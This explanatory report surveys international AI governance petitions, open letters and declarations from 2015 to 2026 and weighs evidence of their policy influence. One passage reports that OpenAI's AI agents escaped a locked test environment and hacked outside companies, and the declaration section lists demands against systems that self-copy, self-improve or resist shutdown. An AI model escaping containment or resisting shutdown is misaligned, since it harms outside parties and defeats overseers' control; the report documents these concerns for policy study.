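# Global AI governance proposals and petitions: what they ask for and how they have influenced policy

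## What kinds of global calls on AI are there, and how can their influence be judged?

Since 2015, scientists, campaigners, AI company staff, celebrities and heads of government have signed public letters, statements, petitions and appeals asking for international limits on artificial intelligence. This report refers to all of these as "calls". The first to draw wide support was about autonomous weapons, which can find, choose and attack targets without human intervention once activated. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned attention to general-purpose AI models, and calls have become frequent since. At least three appeared in September 2026 alone.

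Organisers seek international limits mainly because of competition. A company that slows down alone expects to lose ground to rivals, and a government that restrains its own industry expects other countries to overtake it. Employees of the leading AI companies made this argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The United States, home to most of those companies, has been hostile to international limits. Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

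### From open letter to treaty

An open letter can include an argument for its demand, but it does not bind anyone, including its signatories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published in March 2023, asks a series of questions before making its demand. One, in the copy on Longterm Wiki, is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Some open letters address companies rather than governments. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

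Other organisers cut the text to a single sentence, because every extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a sentence on the risk of human extinction in May 2023. FLI took the same approach in 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and explained in a preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A senator who privately worries about AI may speak up only after seeing that it is respectable to do so. Such short statements are vague, however, and people who agree on one sentence may disagree about every law that could follow from it.

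Mass petitions aim to gather as many names as possible. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online video creators, asks anyone to endorse a global slowdown through international agreements. It collects postal codes so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* instead invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its organisers review each submission before publishing it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) relies heavily on organisations, including an actors' union, a teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders.

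A signature count is hard to interpret without a date and a note of who was allowed to sign. One copy of the superintelligence statement shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters shows 134,015 for the same statement.

In a pledge of self-restraint, signatories make a promise about their own conduct. Signatories of the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons. Company commitments are similar, but a firm makes the promise, usually after talks with a government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia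 signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Seoul promises and the White House accord are both voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce.

A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without becoming legally bound. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched one, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published it with 22 names under it. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times) points out that the declaration neither sets up a UN agency nor specifies a technical threshold for intervention.

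The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a hybrid, signed by nine governments and nine companies. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands (2026) posted the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. Its signatories "commit" to measures that include mechanisms for shutting models down, but these commitments are not legally binding. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Global News quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa, who does not object to the contents but expects them to fail unless regulators follow them up.

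Only a treaty legally binds states, and only those that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened one on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Negotiators can work for years without deciding whether they are writing a treaty or something weaker. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes UN expert talks on autonomous weapons with a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By then, governments had been discussing the subject for more than ten years.

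### Terms that recur in the calls

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The models it covers change as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026.

*Superintelligence* is AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In American official language, the word has recently also come to mean AI in general. President Donald Trump uses it this way, but *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from Common Dreams, explicitly excludes this meaning. In the headline of VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), "SI" means AI in general. The accord deals with matters such as technology theft and the security of ports and power supplies, not with superintelligence in the first sense.

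*Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. If each generation speeds up the development of the next, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards for the point at which AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* are concerned about the same point, because they fear that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

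News reports often confuse three demands for restraint. A *pause* halts some AI development for a fixed time, such as the six months in the letter of March 2023. A *prohibition* has no end date and lapses only if stated conditions are met; for superintelligence, FLI's conditions are broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. The employees' request in July 2026 was milder than pacing, because they asked for the means to slow development without demanding that anyone use them yet. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, noted that they wanted neither a stop nor a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

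A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI to be forbidden everywhere, whatever its benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* distinguishes what people do with AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear launches, from what the systems themselves can do, such as attacking critical infrastructure through computer networks.

*Verification* covers the methods one party to an agreement uses to check that another is keeping it. It differs from testing a model for dangerous abilities, because a government could test every model it knew of and still miss one that a rival was training in secret.

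### The main calls, 2015 to 2026

The table also includes declarations and company commitments, which are as much responses to calls as calls themselves. Where possible, it gives the number of signatures at launch, because later totals keep growing. The red lines call, for example, started with over 200 people and more than 50 organisations, according to the OECD, and has since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. An early figure for the superintelligence statement comes from CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The figure for the Paris summit of February 2025 comes from the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, which reports that the United States and Britain did not sign. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the experts' letter of September 2026.

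| Date | Text | Signatories | Demand or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Jul 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | About 2,400 people and 160 organisations | No part in making or using such weapons |
| Mar 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Over 30,000 people in the end | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
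| May 2023 | CAIS statement on extinction risk | Hundreds of scientists and company leaders | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Published safety plans with risk thresholds |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit declaration | 61 countries, according to Aktuálně.cz | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
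| Sep 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 200 people, according to the OECD | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Oct 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Over 50,000 people, according to CAIS | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Mar 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Unions, religious bodies and campaign groups | Humans in charge of AI |
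| Jul 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Over 1,200 AI company employees | US support for international work on tools for pacing |
| Sep 2026 | Experts' letter on oversight | Over 100 experts, according to Vennavally-Rao | More independent oversight of AI companies |
| Sep 2026 | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | 22 political leaders | Mandatory testing, and work towards an international institution |
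| Oct 2026 | Scientists' letter on containment | About 400 scientists from 34 countries, according to CNA | An international body for containment standards and incident reports |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Shared evaluation methods and early warning of incidents |

### Four kinds of evidence

Organisers like to point to what governments did after a call. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but by itself it proves little. Suppose a lorry hits a pupil outside a school. The following Monday, parents sign a petition for a pedestrian crossing, and on Friday the town council votes to build one. The accident frightened both parents and councillors, so the council might have voted the same way without the petition, and the dates can't show whether it would have.

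When a call and a major event come close together, it is hard to tell which one influenced officials. On 21 July 2026, a week before the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. An official who took up AI safety that August may have been reacting to the hack, the letter or both. Dates are more useful for ruling influence out, because a call cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made.

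Explicit citation by officials is stronger evidence of influence. The governments and companies behind the Paris Call list earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for theirs, including the Seoul commitments and the Finnish-Norwegian call of September. This shows that the drafters knew those texts and wanted to be seen building on them, but they may have written the same text without them, and diplomats often name earlier texts out of courtesy. Five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September call, so they were partly citing themselves. The list includes no scientists' letters or public petitions.

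Officials sometimes say why they proposed a policy. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (A News, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the September initiative responded to concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies. His statement is good evidence that warnings from inside the industry mattered, but it does not show that any one letter did, since company chiefs were giving similar warnings in interviews.

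Similar wording can also suggest a link between texts. One sentence in the employees' July statement begins "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" and goes on to raise the option to buy time, so that people can address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. A sentence in the leaders' September text begins "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society", and the next one mentions addressing risks and strengthening oversight. A match that long is unlikely to be chance. Either somebody drafting the leaders' text had the employees' statement to hand, or the two groups had an adviser in common. The leaders did not include the option to buy time, however. They wrote "must act now" instead, and none of their three demands concerns the speed of development.

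Shorter matches in wording are weaker evidence of influence. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers urged AI companies to join in "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier". The phrase had been in the news for five weeks by then, so the lawmakers could have picked it up from many sources.

The hardest evidence to get is a comparison with what would probably have happened without a call. An investigator can look for plans that officials announced before the call, compare governments that campaigners lobbied with similar ones they left alone, or follow one government over time. Britain, for example, refused the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, was absent from the Finnish-Norwegian list in September 2026, and signed the Paris Call that November. The calls made in between may have contributed, but Britain might well have signed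 without any campaign, because the July break-in also fell in that interval and the Paris Call contained different commitments from the 2025 declaration.

The verb used to describe a call's influence should therefore depend on the evidence. If timing is the only evidence, the policy "followed" the call. If the policy cites the call or matches its wording at length, it "drew on" the call. Saying that the call "changed" the policy requires some reason to think that events would otherwise have gone differently. This standard will miss some real influence, because a minister who reads a letter and quietly changes course may leave no written trace. It also applies separately to each demand, since a government can borrow a call's language, as the leaders did in September, and leave out what its signatories most wanted.

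## What did the open letters of 2023 ask for, and did governments and companies act on them?

The two best-known calls of 2023 were the pause letter, which FLI published on 28 March, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published on 30 May. The pause letter specified an action, the companies that should take it and how long it should last, so anyone can check whether the companies complied. The statement's only request was that the risk be made a priority. By the beginning of November, no leading AI company had paused, while the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both quoted the statement word for word in speeches.

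### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was two weeks old. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". It said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

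During those months, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit compliance. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on regulation. Their requests included new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Governments later did several of these things, though not necessarily because of the letter, since some of the ideas were older.

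The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much computation its training took. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a small model can outperform a large one. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, complained that the threshold was unclear. FLI was more precise in saying that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market.

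According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early signatures included fakes in the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and FLI then began to verify new signatories. Critics also noted that Elon Musk had signed the letter and that the Musk Foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

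### Why experts signed

Few of the experts who signed the letter seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

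Most of these signatories wanted attention, though from different people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

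This is a small sample of people who chose to answer. Most of the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, when the companies had already shown no sign of stopping, so some respondents may have lowered their expectations in hindsight. Even so, the interviews are a reason not to read the signature count as a count of support for a moratorium. (The count itself is uncertain: Struckman and Kupiec put it above 50,000 within two months, while FLI's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026.)

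### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoided most of these disagreements by saying very little in its statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three chief executives had signed the pause letter.

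The one-sentence statement committed its signatories to nothing. An executive could sign it and then start training a larger model without contradicting it. But it was easy for politicians to use, because they could cite the people who were building the technology. The statement also recommended no policy, so politicians could attach it to whatever policy they preferred.

### The objection that the letters distracted from present harms

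The best-known attack on the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cites. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. The DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded, published their response on 31 March.

They objected that FLI had drawn attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They pointed to worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds obscures who is responsible, because it seems to put the software at fault when the firm that built it should be held accountable. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs,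 label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate. They welcomed FLI's proposal for watermarking, which they had also proposed in 2021.

The letter addressed some of the ongoing harms, though its critics said it addressed none. FLI raised machine-made propaganda and job losses and asked for liability rules, but it offered nothing on the taking of data or the treatment of the people who label it. Many signatories shared the critics' worries. Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that doomsday was not upon us and that the task was to deal with "the clear and present danger". Winfield was angry about the pay and conditions of content moderators in Kenya.

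Some defenders of the letters replied that an enormous harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* makes this case against a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Others questioned whether any distraction had taken place. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds that each relies on a causal claim critics have yet to establish, such as that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, or that this investment drew effort away from present harms.

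*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short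 of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

This is fairly good evidence about newspaper readers, but it does not settle what happens inside a ministry, where staff and hours are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question. The record of 2023 is mixed. Britain built its November summit around frontier AI, as the critics had feared, but the EU's AI Act and the American executive order both devote far more space to matters such as discrimination, privacy and employment than to loss of control.

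### No company paused

The day after the letter came out, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it. None of the three companies paused for the six months, which would have run from 28 March to late September. In May, Google told its annual developer conference that it was training Gemini, and when it announced the model in December, it said Gemini scored better than GPT-4 on most tests.

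OpenAI's timetable happened to overlap with the pause FLI requested. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He also said that the letter's framing was wrong and that he preferred audits and safety standards to a fixed pause. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat because of the letter, but admitted it was impossible to know.

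Musk signed the letter but also started a competing AI company. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, almost three weeks before FLI published the letter, and presented the company in July as xAI. It unveiled its first chatbot, Grok, in early November, days after Musk attended the British summit. He broke no promise, and the proposed pause did not cover Grok because it was weaker than GPT-4. But the letter's main complaint was about an "out-of-control race", which xAI joined.

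### What governments did, and when

The dates rule out several claims of influence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 28 Mar 2023 | FLI makes the pause letter public |
| 29 Mar 2023 | Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 17 Apr 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a summit |
| 24 Apr 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
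| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies in the US Senate |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, meets three AI company chiefs |
| 30 May 2023 | CAIS publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 Jun 2023 | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 13 Sep 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
| 26 Oct 2023 | Sunak quotes the extinction statement |
| 30 Oct 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
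| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

The clearest sign of the pause letter in an official text appeared within three weeks. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) published their own letter. All were working on the AI Act, according to Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), and they ranged from Greens to conservatives. They named FLI's letter, distanced themselves from its "more alarmist statements" and endorsed what they called its core message. Their version of that message was that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", and it did not include the call for a pause.

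The lawmakers made two requests of their own. They asked for rules in the AI Act on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their products. The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains such rules, and they have applied since August 2025. But the EU's member states had already put provisions on general-purpose AI into their version of the bill in December 2022, before FLI wrote its pause letter. So although the lawmakers' text drew on that letter, the Act would probably have covered these models anyway. The lawmakers also asked for a global summit convened by Biden and von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Britain later called a summit, but there is no sign that it took the idea from them.

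There is less evidence that the letters influenced policy in Washington. The Senate hearing of 16 May came two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Senators did ask the witnesses about the proposed moratorium, and one witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter calling for it. All three witnesses at a second hearing in July (Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell) had signed the extinction statement, but they were prominent enough to be invited without it. In September two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which Congress did not enact.

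Von der Leyen (2023) cited the extinction statement more prominently, reading it out in full in her State of the Union address and attributing it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts to study AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the same passage, she announced that European start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers. The statement gave von der Leyen no reason to choose between the two measures, though someone who feared extinction might have wanted the panel and been alarmed by the supercomputer access.

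### Bletchley

The case that the calls influenced policy is strongest in Britain, because the government's position changed so quickly. Its white paper of 29 March dismissed existential risk in a phrase, as high in impact and low in probability. Ten weeks later, the government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

The extinction statement probably strengthened a plan for a summit that was already under way. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement came out, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in a panic over the statement at the time. But officials rarely arrange an international summit, with American backing, in a week, and the government had already promised money for its taskforce in April. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) recounts that Altman,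 Hassabis and Amodei visited Sunak in Downing Street on 24 May, and that the government's own note of the meeting mentioned existential threats. All three men also signed the statement, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of their signatures from the effect of that meeting.

Sunak's own explanation suggests that the signatures played a role. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that leaders had a duty to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks. He also told people not to lose sleep over these risks and refused to "rush to regulate". Instead, he offered an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models. The speech used the statement to justify acting, but the policies were his government's own, since the statement contains none.

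Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU then agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, resolved to cooperate on research and on policies suited to each country, and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or mention a pause.

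The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several countries and companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. This partly met FLI's demand for outside scrutiny, though only on a voluntary basis. The British government commissioned Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, to lead a scientific report on frontier AI, and the other countries agreed to support it. Some participants suggested going further by making voluntary commitments legally binding, presuming models dangerous until developers proved them safe, and letting governments test models early in training. The chair recorded these ideas for later summits. Quartz later quoted Sunak as saying the meeting had shown "the political will and the capability to control this technology".

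Two of the products have lasted. Bengio's group published its first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The British institute still exists, but the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Was it simply ChatGPT?

The release of ChatGPT could explain much of this without the letters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives it as the simpler explanation for why investment in AI and worry about AI rose together. People saw the product, investors put in money, and the speed of development then alarmed experts. On this view, the letters were also a result of the chatbot boom, which fits with FLI's use of an OpenAI model as its threshold.

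Officials' own words fit this explanation. The twelve European lawmakers wrote that public access to powerful AI had prompted them to reconsider their work, and only then mentioned FLI. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software imitating his voice. The Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 30 March, two days after the pause letter came out, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month. The regulator's grounds were privacy, the protection of children and a recent data leak, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted the action.

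But ChatGPT explains governments' attention to AI better than it explains their sudden interest in catastrophe. They could have spent 2023 on copyright, school essays and privacy. The British white paper appeared four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4, yet it gave existential risk a single phrase. This suggests that the chatbot alone had not moved ministers on that subject, although white papers take months to write and the wording may have been older than its date. In the following weeks ministers heard from FLI, from the investor Ian Hogarth, whose essay in the *Financial Times* warned of "God-like AI", from Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from the company chiefs. Hogarth became chair of the government's taskforce in June and cited the extinction statement when recruiting for it. The best explanation is that ChatGPT put AI on the agenda and the people who wrote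 and signed the calls helped to add catastrophic risk, partly through the texts and partly through personal access.

### The American executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to the pause letter's demands than anything agreed at Bletchley. FLI had asked for tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, share the results of their safety tests, and declare very large computing clusters. The 10^26 figure was a compute threshold, meaning that the rule applied only to models trained with more computation than that. This also solved FLI's problem of definition, since a company can count operations more easily than it can judge whether a model is "more powerful". The threshold was several times higher than outside estimates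 for GPT-4, so the rule was aimed at future models and did not interrupt current work.

The order does not cite either call. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy since well before both of them. They published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and obtained voluntary promises from leading companies in July 2023. Researchers had also proposed monitoring computing power before FLI did. By the standard set out earlier, we can say only that the order followed the pause letter and resembled part of it. The Bletchley summit did not cause the order, because Biden signed it two days before the summit opened. *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reported that the Americans used the summit to announce their own AI Safety Institute.

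The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised. He could do this without Congress, which had never made the reporting duty law. In June 2025 his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. A California law enacted that September uses the same threshold as the order, requiring large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish their safety plans.

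## What do the calls to prohibit superintelligence ask for?

In 2023, FLI requested a pause of at least six months. Its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, sets no end date. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Lawmakers in Washington and London have since proposed their own bans, which both governments oppose.

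### Thirty words

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines superintelligence in the preamble, not in the sentence itself, as AI that outperforms people at "essentially all cognitive tasks". By this definition, a system that beats every mathematician but cannot run a small business is not superintelligence. FLI also notes in the preamble that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade. The prohibition covers development, so it would have to apply before anyone had a finished system to test. FLI did not say at what point work on an ordinary general-purpose model becomes work on superintelligence.

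FLI also did not say who should enforce the ban. The 2023 letter at least named AI labs and, failing them, governments. The 2025 sentence has no addressee, and it leaves open whether one country should ban superintelligence alone or wait for others. (Several groups have since drafted treaties to fill this gap.)

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean a survey of researchers, a report by an international panel or a vote of national academies. Each would need a rule about who counts as an expert and how many dissenters are too many. Scientists would also have to agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", which is a forecast about what companies and governments will do. When FLI and its allies reused the clause in March 2026, they changed "will be" to "can be". If a laboratory proved a safe method but a careless rival planned to ignore it, only the later wording would be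 satisfied.

"Strong public buy-in" is even vaguer. It could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or several favorable polls, and FLI did not say which countries' publics have to agree. If superintelligence would affect everyone, the consent of Americans alone seems insufficient, but no existing institution could obtain consent from the whole world.

Under this wording, the ban must stay in place until both conditions are met, but it does not have to be lifted then. Someone who never wants superintelligence can therefore sign alongside someone who hopes to build it in ten years.

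### Who signed

Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists some of the first signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. Other signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, several British and European parliamentarians, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. CAIS counted five Nobel laureates and thought the group was the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

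Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed the 2023 extinction statement, were not among them. FLI's list of its open letters gives the highest count of signatures, 134,015.

### Is it a ban?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it could cause human extinction, in a note that Castanet quotes. He denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

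The first condition partly supports him. Many countries forbid the sale of a new medicine until trials show it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But a drug company can run the trials and apply for approval. An AI company could not create a scientific consensus on its own, and FLI proposed no procedure for applying.

Russell's reading does not fit well with the second condition for lifting the prohibition, which is political consent. Even if every scientist agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, the statement would still prohibit it if most people did not want it. Some of the worries in the preamble, such as economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, would also remain after any amount of safety engineering.

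### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a coalition that FLI helped to organise made the prohibition on superintelligence one of its 34 principles. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that the coalition's supporters include unions, churches, progressive groups and conservative media figures. The principles also cover issues such as children's safety and monopolies, and call for criminal liability for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

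Three of the additions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* bear directly on superintelligence:

- Powerful systems must have an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly.
- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development begins if it is not obvious that people could control them. The reviewers must have the authority to forbid a project.
- Developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

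These demands would take effect much sooner than the prohibition. A company that has not built superintelligence would still have to show a reviewer its plans for its next highly autonomous model. The ban on self-improvement would affect work that companies already do, since they use AI models to help build new ones. The declaration does not specify how much human direction would keep this work from counting as "autonomous".

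In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel argued for an off-switch amendment, which the campaign group ControlAI published as its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November it still signed the Paris Call, whose non-binding commitments include shutdown mechanisms.

The declaration now has 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supports only its "spirit" and says that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. According to *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026), the organisers deliberately left out representatives of the AI industry. By December, however, the website listed Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as one of its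 four leading names. In November 2025 Suleyman had set up a team to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays under human control. He may think that this work is compatible with the declaration, in which case he and Bannon interpret the clause they both signed differently.

### What the polls asked

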